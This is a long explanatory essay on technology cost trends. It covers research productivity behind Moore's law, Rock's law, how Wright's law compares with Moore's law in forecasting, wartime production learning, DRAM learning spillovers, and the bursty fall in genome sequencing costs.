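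In a September 2021 reply, which Guzey and colleagues printed as an appendix, Bloom and colleagues asked whether anyone really believes that the same number of equally good researchers worked on Moore's law in 1975 and 2005. The question appeals to common sense and adds no new data. But Guzey and colleagues had already called constant effort implausible and presented their four assumptions as a hypothetical exercise. Both sides thus think that effort rose, but they disagree about how precisely anyone can estimate the increase.

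Later research has mostly concerned the wider economy. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of US firms over 45 years and found that firms now get more patents for each unit of research. But after they accounted for patents, the average firm's growth had declined. This supports Guzey's complaint about the word "ideas" and does not refute the claim about growth, although patents are a poor measure of how much a chip has improved. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) still cite the original chip result in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as evidence that computer hardware has needed much more research labour to maintain the same rate of progress.

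### If effort had stopped growing

The study's figures make it possible to estimate what would have happened if the industry had stopped adding researchers. Bloom and colleagues suggest a simple model for this. Leaving out a constant, it is:

growth rate = S × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the number of transistors on a chip, and β measures how quickly further progress becomes harder. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep growth constant forever. If β is above zero, effort has to grow at β times the growth rate of A to keep the trend straight. Effort grew by 6.8% a year and transistor counts by 35%, so:

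β = 0.068 / 0.35 ≈ 0.19

Each doubling of A divides research productivity by 2^0.19, or about 1.14, so each doubling takes about 14% more effort than the last.

Now suppose that effort stays at its current level from some date onwards. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, give the general solution of this type of equation. With S fixed, it becomes:

growth rate after t years = 0.35 / (1 + 0.068t)

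| Years after the freeze | Growth per year | Doubling time | Increase in transistors with frozen effort | Increase if effort keeps growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 2.0 years | – | – |
| 10 | 21% | 3.3 years | 14-fold | 33-fold |
| 20 | 15% | 4.7 years | 83-fold | 1,100-fold |
| 43 | 9% | 7.8 years | 1,100-fold | 3.4 million-fold |

The last row covers the whole study period. If the industry had kept its effort at the 1971 level, chips in 2014 would have had about as many transistors as real chips had in 1991. The exact figures depend on whose research the estimate includes. After twenty years, the doubling time is 3.9 years with the narrow eightfold estimate and 5.0 years with the 26-fold one.

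This illustrates the model and is not a forecast, because the chip industry never froze its effort. In the model, firms can also buy research in any quantity, but real projects often have a minimum size. Half the money for a new lithography machine may produce the machine much later, or never. The model also has no physical limits, so its chips keep improving forever, however slowly.

Kevin Kelly expected constant effort to produce exponential progress. In the model, constant effort still produces a great deal of progress in the same direction, but the doubling time does not stay constant. Every number in the table is consistent with the weaker claim that chips were bound to get denser.

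### Rock's law

Research budgets leave out most of the cost of building factories, which has also risen steeply. Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock and also called Moore's second law, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. By 2015, a new one cost about $14 billion.

At that rate, a factory would cost about $94 billion in 2026. Actual costs seem to have risen more slowly. LaPedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, gives $20 billion as the popular estimate for a leading-edge factory in May 2026, but thinks it is too low. He points to Terafab, which Elon Musk's companies plan to build in Texas. Its first phases would cost $55 billion. But Terafab is unusually large, and the cost of several phases is hard to compare with that of one ordinary factory.

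Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* has a more useful estimate because it gives the production capacity. A production unit that starts about 20,000 wafers a month on the newest 2-nanometre technology costs $25 billion to $35 billion. TSMC's proposal for Texas would cost $22.6 billion, including $14 billion for tools and equipment. If the true cost is $20 billion to $35 billion, costs have risen by a factor of 1.4 to 2.5 since 2015, doubling every 8 to 21 years. The comparison is rough because the factories differ in size.

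Rock's law doesn't by itself make transistors more expensive. In four years, a factory's price would double, but density would double twice, so the same number of wafers would yield four times as many transistors. The factory cost per transistor would halve. But a company has to pay for the whole factory before it can sell any chips made there, and then sell enough of them to earn the money back.

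Companies can also decline to pay for a better method that is already for sale. LaPedus reports that a current EUV lithography machine costs about $180 million, and that ASML's next version, which prints finer lines, costs $400 million. TSMC, the leading manufacturer, intends to keep using the cheaper machines until at least 2029. Price was probably not the only reason, because the new machine also prints a smaller area at a time, which makes it awkward for large chips.

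### Cause or effect?

The industry pays for research and factories largely out of its sales, so higher spending could be a result of progress rather than its cause. In July 2026, after record quarterly earnings, TSMC committed another $100 billion to Arizona and might invest up to $64 billion worldwide that year, according to *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026). *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (IBTimes UK) reports that the Arizona plan has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion, for ten factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. TSMC attributes the expansion to strong demand from American customers.

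Research budgets can follow sales in the same way. If every company spends a fixed share of its revenue on research, effort rises with sales, even if the extra researchers achieve little. World chip sales in the first quarter of 2026 were 79% higher than a year earlier, mostly because of demand for AI. If research budgets had risen by the same proportion, measured research productivity would have fallen by 44% even though chips were no harder to improve, because the new researchers could not yet have affected any chip on sale.

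Bloom and colleagues accept part of this. Their β for chips is about 0.2, compared with 3.4 for the US economy, so by their measure chips are among the easiest things to keep improving. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because effort grew so quickly, and they think effort grew because demand for better chips made the extra research worth its cost.

That explanation also answers an objection from Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*. They argue that if research had become so much less productive, managers would have noticed and cut their budgets. Instead budgets grew, and they estimate that the return on an extra dollar of research in US manufacturing has doubled since the 1970s. But research can become less productive in Bloom's sense while becoming more profitable, because a return in dollars depends on the size of the market as well as the size of the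 improvement. If a researcher produces one-eighteenth of the percentage gain in a market 100 times as large, the gain is worth more than five times as much.

Erdil and colleagues raise a more serious statistical problem. When effort and output both grow exponentially, the data show the ratio of their growth rates but not whether one caused the other. They tested this on the study's figures for the US economy, where the number of researchers and productivity rise so nearly in parallel that 67 years of data carry about as much information as three independent observations. They could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity, and they think a similar criticism applies to the study's other cases.

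The problem is worse for chips because Bloom and colleagues assumed a constant growth rate. Their figures would be the same whether growth continued at 35% a year regardless of spending or needed 18 times the effort to stay at that rate. The study therefore refutes Kelly only if we already believe that research effort matters. It does rule out the assumption in many economic models that more researchers brought proportionally faster growth.

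The better evidence that effort mattered comes from particular projects. Intel was funding EUV lithography in 1992, 27 years before anyone sold a product made with it, and paid for that work with profits from earlier chips. Each generation of chips therefore helped to fund research for a much later one. Intel's steady research spending during the dot-com crash fits the same pattern.

More money didn't always help, as the stall in clock speeds shows. *Below the Surface* (2026) cautions that for Moore's law, physical limits and rising production costs act at the same time and are hard to separate. A company spends more for each gain whether it is approaching a physical limit or its suppliers have raised their prices, so the two cases look alike in the spending figures. But finding a cheaper supplier could restore the old pace only in the second case.

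## Do costs fall with time or with production?

Research spending and chip density rose together for so long that the figures alone can't show which caused the other. It is similarly hard to tell whether costs fall because time passes and knowledge spreads, or because factories get better at making a product as they make more of it. The trend looks automatic if costs fall with time, but it depends on people continuing to buy the product if costs fall with production.

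### Two formulas

Economists who compare many technologies use "Moore's law" more loosely than chipmakers do. They mean that the cost of a product falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost after t years = cost today × e^(−mt)

Here m is the continuous rate of decline. If m is 0.223, the cost falls by 20% a year. Time is the only variable on the right-hand side, so neither a boom nor a slump should affect the cost.

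Wright's law replaces time with the total number of units ever made:

cost = cost of the first unit × (total units made)^(−w)

saving from each doubling = 1 − 2^(−w)

If w is 0.322, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the unit cost by 20%. If the first unit costs $1,000, the second costs $800, the fourth $640 and the eighth $512. Economists call this percentage saving the learning rate. Most published rates lie between 5% and 40%, according to *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018), but the rates for minerals and fossil fuels are close to zero.

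The law is named after Theodore Wright, who described the pattern in aircraft manufacturing in 1936. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied only better ways of making a fixed design. Progress in chips has come largely from new designs, so applying the law to chips goes beyond his evidence.

### Why the formulas are hard to tell apart

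In 1979 Devendra Sahal, who studied technological change, showed that the two laws can describe exactly the same history. Suppose total production grows exponentially at a continuous rate g, so that it is multiplied by e^(gt) after t years. Putting this into Wright's formula multiplies the cost by e^(−wgt). That is Moore's formula, with:

m = w × g

If the cost falls by 20% each time total production doubles, and total production doubles every year, the cost falls by 20% every year. Someone who saw only the costs would conclude that they depended on time rather than production.

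Wright's law and Moore's law make different predictions only when production stops growing exponentially. If a product costs $100 after 1,000 units have been made, and the total keeps doubling every year, both laws predict a cost of $11 after ten years. If the factory instead makes a steady 1,000 units a year, Moore's law still predicts $11, but Wright's law predicts $46.

Real records rarely offer such a clear contrast. The figures below come from *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). Lafond, Bailey and colleagues had to estimate how many units firms had made before each record began.

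| Product | Yearly fall in cost | Time for total production to double | Fitted saving per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 14 months | 44% |
| DRAM | 36% | 13 months | 38% |
| Solar panels | 11% | 26 months | 23% |
| Wind turbines | 4% | 23 months | 5% |
| Isopropyl alcohol | 4% | 30 years | 69% |

For transistors, multiplying the learning exponent w by the growth rate of production g gives a cost decline of 0.494 a year, and the measured decline is 0.498. Rhines could draw Moore's law as a learning curve because these two figures agree, but they would be just as close if production had no effect on cost.

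The last two rows are harder to explain by production alone. Both products became about 4% cheaper each year, although total production of wind turbines doubled about 15 times as often as that of isopropyl alcohol, a common solvent. For Wright's law to fit both, turbine makers must have learned very little from each doubling and solvent makers an implausible amount. The solvent's record covers only nine years, in which total production rose by about a fifth, so the 69% is an extrapolation to a full doubling. Something other than accumulated production probably made the solvent cheaper.

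### Forecasting contests

Researchers have also compared how well the laws forecast costs. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of records. They fitted each formula to the data up to a given year, forecast later costs and measured the errors, then repeated this from every other usable year.

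Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The difference between them grew in longer forecasts but was only borderline statistically significant. The choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice of formula. For example, the costs of beer and aluminium were easy to forecast with any formula.

A formula that used only each year's production made worse short-range forecasts, which suggests that both experience and the savings from running a large factory lower costs. Another formula, which combined time with total production, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it. Total production had risen so smoothly over time that the formula could not reliably separate the effects of the two.

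To show how large the errors were, they used solar prices up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from household panels. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, give or take a factor of about five.

Lafond and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 51 technologies and again found Wright's law only slightly better. They also gave it an unfair advantage by using the actual production figures for the forecast years, which a real forecaster would have to guess. An earlier comparison by Alberth had found Wright's law far superior, but he forecast a certain number of doublings of production ahead rather than a certain number of years.

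Even large swings in annual production do little to distinguish the laws, because they change cumulative production proportionally less. Suppose a factory has made 1,000 units and planned to make another 1,000 this year, but a slump cuts that to 500. At a 20% learning rate, the cost falls by 12% this year instead of 20%. DRAM prices typically end a year about 30% below or 45% above where their trend would put them, so this difference would be too small to notice.

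### Turning past scatter into a range

A single forecast is of little use without some idea of how wrong it might be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out for Moore's law. They treated the cost as a random walk: each year it changes by its average percentage plus a random shock, and later years don't undo the shock. The typical error, measured in natural logarithms, is then:

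typical error = K × √(h + h²/n)

K is the scatter of past yearly changes around their average, h is the number of years ahead, and n is the number of past changes in the record. The first term under the root comes from new shocks, which add up over time. The second comes from error in estimating the average. A small error in the average matters little after one year but a lot after twenty, and a longer record tends to reduce it.

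The formula was tested on 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each based on six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time as the formula predicted but were about 1.4 times as large, because good years tended to follow good years. The forecast range was widened to match. More than about 11 years ahead, costs also tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast.

The transistor data has 37 past changes and a K of 0.24, so the adjusted typical error after ten years is about 1.2. Doubling that error gives a 95% range of roughly a factor of ten in each direction. The central forecast is for transistors to become about 150 times cheaper, but the range runs from 15 to 1,500 times, even though this is one of the steadiest fast trends on record.

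DNA sequencing was the fastest-improving of the 53 technologies and also had the largest scatter, with a K of 0.83. The series ended in 2013, when a genome cost about $5,000. Continuing the trend to May 2022 gives a cost of about $4, but the true cost was about $500. The forecast was wrong by a factor of more than 100. The true cost was still well within the forecast's 95% range, but that range ran from less than a cent to more than $15,000, and a laboratory could hardly have planned a budget around it.

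The same approach works for Wright's law. Lafond and colleagues applied both laws to solar panels, assuming that total production would keep growing at its past rate. The two laws gave almost the same central forecast, a fall in cost of about 11% a year, and almost the same range around it.

These tests included only technologies that had clearly improved. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, among them crude oil and nuclear power. Someone forecasting nuclear costs in the 1960s would not have known to leave them out, so the ranges understate the risk of a failed forecast.

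### Cheaper products also sell more

A good forecast does not reveal a cause, because the causation could run from cost to production. Suppose a product becomes 20% cheaper every year, however many units anyone makes. Suppose also that a 1% price cut raises sales by about 2%, and that sales would have grown by 28% a year without any price cuts. Production then doubles every year:

(1 / 0.8)² × 1.28 = 2

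A graph of cost against total production would show a perfect 20% learning rate, even though nobody had learned anything from production. William Nordhaus made this criticism of experience curves in 2014 with a slightly more general model.

Some technologies also improve before there is any production to learn from. Lafond and colleagues cite Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee, who found large improvements in technologies that nobody was yet selling in quantity.

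### American factories in the Second World War

To test whether higher production lowers costs, researchers need a period when something other than price set demand. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) studies American military production in the Second World War. US defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and the armed forces ordered what the fighting required. As a review board put it in 1943, "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Production also rose, levelled off and fell, so it was less closely correlated with time than it is in peacetime.

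Monthly production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labour per car kept falling. That fits learning as total production grew better than it fits savings from a high rate of output, although a steady decline over time would look similar.

The study therefore estimated both effects at once, in three sets of data:

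| Data | Series | Average monthly fall in cost | Saving per doubling | Share of the fall that followed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 152 | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of military products | 523 | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by military branch | 7 | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

Production and time each account for roughly half of the fall in costs. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the published version, reaches the same conclusion. When the researchers ignored time, they found a saving of 20% per doubling in the labour data, the same figure Wright had found for aircraft. A conventional learning curve would therefore have overstated the effect of production.

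The contract prices are the weakest evidence. In that data, the effect of production was not statistically significant after controlling for time, and it disappeared when each branch had its own time trend. The results for both contract prices and unit costs also depend partly on guesses about how much firms had produced before the war, but only implausible guesses raised the share attributed to time above about 70%.

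"Time" in these estimates covers everything that made products cheaper regardless of how many a factory had made, including new machinery, ideas from other industries and government research, which grew quickly during the war. It therefore includes deliberate effort, not just progress that happens by itself. "Production" covers any effort that grew with output. The study shows that a surge in orders can lower costs, but not whether costs would have fallen without research. The factories were mostly making fixed designs in bulk, as in Wright's study, so these estimates may not apply to chips.

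### Learning in memory chips

*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) used quarterly firm-level data on seven generations of DRAM chips from 1974 to 1992. The cost of a chip fell by an average of 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. A firm learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one, and it learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones.

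A firm can still learn more in total from its rivals' production than from its own. If a firm makes a tenth of the world's chips, its rivals make nine times as many. The firm learns a third as much from each of their chips as from each of its own, so it gets three-quarters of its useful experience from its rivals. This helps to explain how Japanese and later Korean firms could replace American ones without the trend stopping.

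Learning within one generation can't produce the long-run trend unless it carries over to the next. Irwin and Klenow found that learning carried over in only two of the seven generations. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found that carryover was common in EPROMs, a type of memory that keeps its data when the power is off.

Even if everything learned from making one generation of DRAM had carried over to the next, it would not have been enough to explain the fall in price. Total production doubled every 13 months, so a 20% learning rate would cut the price by about 18% a year, half the 36% that DRAM achieved. The comparison is rough because each new generation also put more bits on a chip. Much of the gain came from finer lines and new designs, which factories could not get simply by making more of the old chip.

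### Why some technologies improve faster

Neither law explains why doubling cumulative production cuts costs by 40% in one industry and 5% in another. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009), by James McNerney and colleagues, offers one explanation, which is that parts are harder to improve when they depend on each other.

In their model, a product consists of many parts, each with its own cost. An engineer picks a part and tries a new version at random, which also changes the cost of every part that depends on it. The engineer keeps the change only if those parts together become cheaper. Let d be the number of parts that change together, counting the first one. In the simplest case:

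1. To beat the current design, all d parts have to be cheap at once. When costs have halved, the chance of this is only 1/2^d of what it was.
2. Halving the cost again therefore takes 2^d times as many attempts in total.
3. The cost is proportional to (number of attempts)^(−1/d).

This relationship has the same form as Wright's law, with attempts at improvement in place of units produced. The exponent is 1/(dγ), where d is the number of parts that have to change together and γ measures how hard a single part is to improve. If γ is 1, doubling the number of attempts cuts the cost by 50% when each part can be changed on its own, by 21% when three parts have to change together, and by 7% when ten do.

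The model also shows why the argument over time and production may be misplaced. If engineers make one attempt for every thousand units sold, costs follow production. If the number of attempts grows exponentially for some other reason, such as rising research budgets, costs fall steadily with time. If the number of attempts stays the same each year, progress slows, as it does in Bloom's model when research effort stops growing.

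Chips fit the model only partly. Chipmaking has many interdependent steps, which should make it slow to improve, yet it improved faster than almost anything else. Engineers followed Dennard's rule for changing every dimension of a transistor together, rather than trying changes at random.

### When a smooth curve turns

In *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) found that the cost of building American coal power stations fell from 1902 to 1970. It then rose until 1990, partly because new stations needed pollution controls. Extrapolating from the nearly seventy years of decline would not have predicted this rise. Wright's law can't describe it even in hindsight, because under the law costs fall as the total number of stations ever built increases, and that total can't decrease.

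A long, smooth decline in cost is good evidence that the next few years will resemble the last few if the conditions behind it persist, but it does not identify those conditions. Suppose a product's total production doubles every two years and its cost falls by 11% a year. This record is consistent with the decline depending on time, production, or both. If demand then jumps and total production starts doubling every year, the cost will still fall by 11% a year if only time matters, by about 15% if time and production matter equally, and by 20% if only production matters.

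Lafond and colleagues left DNA sequencing out of their comparison because they had no figures for how much DNA laboratories had sequenced.

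## Why did the cost of sequencing fall in bursts?

The laboratories behind NHGRI's cost series did keep such figures for their own work. They reported their costs every three to six months for two decades, so we can match changes in cost with changes in the laboratory. The cost of a genome fell fairly steadily until 2007, then fell much faster over the next four years as the laboratories replaced Sanger sequencing with next-generation machines. After that it fell slowly, apart from one sudden drop in 2015.

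### What the figures measure

Wetterstrand and LoTempio report in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that NHGRI and the sequencing centres it funds began working out how to count costs in 1998, and that the centres sent in their first formal reports in 2001. By then the Human Genome Project, the international effort to sequence the first human genome, had finished its draft, so the cost series leaves out the most expensive genome. NHGRI estimates that the draft cost about $300 million and completing it another $150 million.

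For most of the period, the figures aren't the cost of any genome that a centre actually sequenced. Until 2009 the centres worked mainly on other species, such as the chicken, the honeybee and the sea urchin. NHGRI took their average cost for reading a million bases and scaled it up:

cost per genome = cost per million bases × 3,000 × coverage

Coverage is the average number of times a laboratory reads each base. It has to be well above one, because the pieces of DNA come from random places in the genome and single readings contain errors. NHGRI assumed sixfold coverage for Sanger sequencing, so a cost of $397 per million bases in October 2007 worked out to $7.1 million per genome.

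NHGRI's reported sequencing cost includes the price of each machine, spread over three years, but leaves out quality control, project management and the development of new technology. Leaving out development matters most here, because the reported cost can fall sharply no matter how much someone spent inventing the new machine. The figures did include some technology and software development during the Human Genome Project, but NHGRI dropped it in the funding period that began in 2004. The reported cost roughly halved between October 2003 and April 2004, and this accounting change may explain some of the drop.

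The series stops in May 2022. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that one curve can still describe a field whose machines produce such different kinds of data. The centres had also almost stopped sequencing for the programme. The centres' last two reports each cover enough DNA for about 23 human genomes, compared with about 13,000 in one quarter of 2020, so the final figure of $525 is based on very little sequencing.

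### Five rates of decline

The costs listed by Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, fall into five periods:

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Number of halvings | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 – October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 3.7 | 20 months |
| October 2007 – October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | 9.9 | 5 months |
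| October 2011 – April 2015 | $7,743 | $4,211 | 0.9 | 48 months |
| April – July 2015 | $4,211 | $1,363 | 1.6 | 2 months |
| July 2015 – May 2022 | $1,363 | $525 | 1.4 | 60 months |

Nearly two-thirds of the halvings came in the four years after October 2007 and in a single quarter of 2015, which together make up a fifth of the record. Dividing a curve like this means choosing the boundaries with hindsight, and the quarterly figures fluctuate. For example, the cost was $454 in May 2021, and ending the last period there would shorten its halving time from 60 months to 44, which is still far longer than the five months it took in the four years after October 2007.

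In October 2007, sequencing a genome cost only modestly less than the $11.9 million given by the Moore's law line on NHGRI's chart. Four years later, it cost nearly 400 times less than the line's value. Since then, the cost has fallen more slowly than Moore's law, dropping 15-fold by May 2022 while the line dropped 38-fold.

In *More than Moore's Mores* (2018), the historian Joseph November argues that a flattering comparison with computers helped persuade the American public to be patient when medical benefits from genomics were slow to arrive. He considers the trends in computing and sequencing almost wholly different phenomena.

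### How Sanger sequencing works

In Sanger sequencing, a laboratory mixes many copies of one piece of DNA with an enzyme that builds matching strands one base at a time. The mixture contains the four ordinary bases and a small amount of altered ones, which stop a strand from growing. Each type of altered base carries a dye of a different colour. A strand can pick up an altered base at any point, so the reaction produces strands of every length, and the colour of each strand identifies its last base.

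An electric field then pulls the strands through a gel, where short strands move faster than long ones. A detector records the strands' colours in the order they arrive. If the new strand begins GATC, the detector records the colour for G first, followed by those for A, T and C. The method reads 500 to 600 bases at a time, but each piece of DNA needs its own reaction and its own path through the gel.

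Laboratories originally poured the gel between two glass plates. In the late 1990s they switched to machines that pulled each sample through its own hair-thin tube, called a capillary. Many of these machines had 96 capillaries and read about 50,000 bases per run.

Collins, Morgan and Patrinos write in *The Human Genome Project* (2003) that these machines brought a much-needed gain in efficiency, although the machines worked poorly for the first few months. Laboratories also had better enzymes and dyes, and needed fewer people to prepare and track samples. In the mid-1980s, the best-equipped laboratories read about 1,000 bases a day. By January 2000, the project's 20 centres together read 1,000 a second.

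Much of this work resembled running a factory. In *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond*, Schloss quotes a scientist who visited a Motorola phone factory with colleagues to see its assembly line. They learned to check quality at every step of a 30- or 40-step process. If each of 30 steps works 95% of the time, 21% of samples get through all of them, compared with 74% if each step works 99% of the time. Laboratories could therefore more than triple their usable output without new inventions, by making each step slightly more reliable.

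The Broad Institute in Massachusetts was especially good at keeping sequencing costs low, which an MIT thesis, *Deoxyribonucleic acid of a high-performing manufacturing organization*, attributes to industrial-scale processes. The institute's slides from 2005, on MIT OpenCourseWare, show the cost of Sanger sequencing falling about tenfold in seven years, or halving roughly every two years.

These gains seem to have been shrinking. In NHGRI's series, the cost halved every 14 months until April 2004, then every 28 months until October 2007, although the change in bookkeeping may exaggerate the difference.

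### Reading every fragment at once

Next-generation machines don't sort strands by length. The most widely used ones, made by the American company Illumina, work like this:

1. The laboratory cuts the DNA into short fragments and attaches them to a glass surface.
2. An enzyme copies each fragment where it sits, producing a cluster of identical strands that is bright enough for a camera to see.
3. The machine washes dyed bases over the surface. Each base carries a chemical block, so every strand grows by exactly one base.
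4. A camera records the colour of each cluster, which identifies the base it has just gained.
5. The machine removes the dyes and blocks, then returns to step 3.

After 100 rounds, the machine has read 100 bases of every fragment. One wash of chemicals serves all the clusters, so if engineers fit twice as many into the same area, each round yields twice as many bases at little extra cost. Chipmakers benefit in a similar way when they print more transistors on the same area of silicon. Doubling the output of a capillary machine, by contrast, takes twice as many reactions and either more tubes or more runs.

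The main drawback is that the readings are short, usually 75 to 150 bases in NHGRI's data, so laboratories need more of them. NHGRI raised its assumed coverage to tenfold in January 2008 and thirtyfold in April. Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost of reading a million bases fell 26-fold, from $397 to $15. Because each genome now needed five times as much reading, the cost per genome fell only about fivefold.

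The cost of a genome fell fivefold in six months, as much as it had in the previous four years with Sanger sequencing. But most of the drop came after the centres had adopted the new method, with the cost falling another 175-fold from April 2008 to October 2011. The switch mattered mainly because it gave engineers a method with far more room for improvement.

Sequencing output then rose quickly. In mid-2008, all the Illumina machines at the Wellcome Trust Sanger Institute, one of the world's largest centres, read about 64 billion bases a week, according to *A large genome center's improvements to the Illumina sequencing system* (2008). Two years later, a single new machine, the HiSeq 2000, could read 25 billion a day, according to Drug Discovery and Development's *System Sequences Two Human Genomes in a Single Run* (2010). In less than three days, it could read as many bases as the Broad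 could read in a year with all its Sanger sequencing machines.

The centres also kept making smaller improvements. Staff at the Sanger Institute changed Illumina's standard procedure for preparing DNA to make it more reliable and to reduce bias, the tendency for some parts of a genome to be read more often than others. Bias wastes money because a laboratory has to keep reading the whole genome until it has covered the parts that are read least often. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand consider such savings significant, along with those from using fewer chemicals and working at a larger scale, but they attribute most of the fall in cost to the machines, especially since 2007.

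Some of the expertise centres had built up with Sanger sequencing lost its value. Dolgin reported in *Broad cuts 24 genomics staff* that the Broad had laid off 24 people whose jobs the new machines had made obsolete.

### The drop in 2015

In January 2014 Illumina announced the HiSeq X. On its earlier machines, clusters formed at random places on the surface, so some were too close together for the camera to tell apart and some space went unused. The new surface had billions of tiny wells at fixed positions, and Illumina (2014) said that one run could read 6 billion clusters. Krol (2014) reported in *What You Need to Know About Illumina's New Sequencers* that the chemistry was also about four times as fast and the scanning six times as fast.

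Illumina said that these machines could sequence a human genome for $1,000. About $800 of this paid for chemicals, $135 for the machine and $65 for labour and preparing the sample. A full run took 300 rounds and used $12,750 of chemicals, or about $40 per round. Each round read 6 billion bases. But only large centres could get this price, because Illumina sold the machines in sets of at least ten, starting at $10 million, according to MIT Technology Review's *Does Illumina Have the First $1,000 Genome?* (2014).

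Wetterstrand and LoTempio attribute the 2015 drop to the HiSeq X, but say its chemistry was largely unchanged and the gain came from running many machines in parallel. Running more machines raises output but doesn't necessarily make each base cheaper to sequence, so the denser surface probably did more to reduce the cost.

Illumina planned to ship the first HiSeq X machines in March 2014, more than a year before NHGRI's cost figures dropped. Those figures average all the work at the funded centres, which were also still using older machines. The HiSeq X could initially sequence only whole human genomes, and human disease projects jumped from 40% to 92% of the centres' output at about the time of the drop. The cost may therefore have fallen suddenly partly because the centres moved most of their work to the new machines at once.

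Companies also tend to announce lower costs than laboratories are paying at the time. Illumina claimed a genome for under $10,000 in March 2010, but NHGRI's series didn't reach that level until October 2011. The series first fell below $1,000 in February 2019, five years after Illumina announced a $1,000 genome.

### The genome that made the others cheaper

Laboratories could use short readings because they already had a complete human genome to compare them with. A computer matches each reading to the most similar place in this reference genome. Without a reference, the computer has to work out the order of the readings from their overlaps. This is much harder when the readings are short, because the genome contains many repeated stretches and short readings from different copies look the same.

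Since January 2008, NHGRI has assumed that laboratories have a reference genome, so its later figures give the cost of a different product from its earlier ones. Part of the fall in cost comes from no longer having to assemble each genome from scratch. Wetterstrand and LoTempio write that the $1,000 genome "is really the $1000 alignment". Krol similarly notes that the HiSeq X left significant gaps, including in the repeats that cause Huntington's disease.

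Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand estimate that a high-quality genome assembled from much longer reads costs about $20,000, nearly 40 times the last figure in the series. That assembly is also better than the 2001 draft, so neither number gives a like-for-like comparison over the whole period. NHGRI estimates that the reference genome cost between $500 million and $1 billion to produce, and every laboratory that uses it saves money without having paid for it.

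### Neither time nor experience fits

Because the centres recorded how much DNA they had sequenced, we can check whether the cost followed an experience curve. The last column shows how much the cost per genome fell with each doubling of the centres' total output:

| Period | Growth in total output | Saving per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 – October 2007 | 35-fold | 40% |
| October 2007 – October 2011 | 870-fold | 50% |
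| October 2011 – April 2015 | 3.9-fold | 27% |
| April – July 2015 | 1.4-fold | 92% |
| July 2015 – May 2022 | 7.7-fold | 28% |

Under Wright's law, the saving would be the same in every row. These rates are rough because they leave out sequencing by other laboratories, which would change the results. But it is hard to see how experience could have cut the cost by two-thirds in three months when total output grew by only a third.

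Even the good fit from 2007 to 2011 is misleading. NHGRI's funding for the centres fell from about $124 million in 2007 to about $110 million in 2011, yet their quarterly output grew about 3,500-fold. This was possible only because each base had become so much cheaper to sequence. Lower costs were driving production at least as much as the reverse, which is the problem Nordhaus raised about experience curves.

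A constant rate of decline over time fits badly too. The average halving time of 14 months implies a cost of about $260,000 in October 2011, which is 33 times the real cost. Forecasters using only recent data would have done even worse. In October 2007, someone who extended the trend of the previous six years would have expected a genome to cost $1.3 million four years later, but it cost $7,743. In October 2011, someone who extended the trend of the previous four years would have expected a cost of $20 by April 2015, but it was still $4,211.

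Kurzweil's curve for computing rises smoothly from one technology to the next. Sequencing also moved to a new method as the old one was slowing down, but the cost then fell four times as fast for four years, and afterwards about a tenth as fast. Perhaps somebody was bound to try reading fragments in parallel once cameras, dyes and enzymes were good enough. But a laboratory could not have predicted from the Sanger cost figures that this would happen in 2008, or how much cheaper it would make sequencing a genome.

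## Who paid for cheaper sequencing, and why did the decline stall?

By 2004, improving Sanger sequencing further had become "an increasingly marginal exercise", according to *DNA sequencing at 40* (Shendure, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2017). That year the US National Human Genome Research Institute began ten years of grants to replace the method, with the eventual aim of sequencing a genome for $1,000. By late 2011 the cost had fallen faster than planned, but it then fell much more slowly as Illumina came to dominate the market.

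### Getting grants for machines

NHGRI belongs to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where panels of scientists score each research proposal. Officials planning the Human Genome Project in the late 1980s worried that ordinary panels would turn down a proposal to build a faster machine because it didn't test a biological hypothesis. Cheryl Corsaro, who organised the first genomics panels, remembered an attitude that a laboratory could develop technology "on a back burner" without a separate grant for that work.

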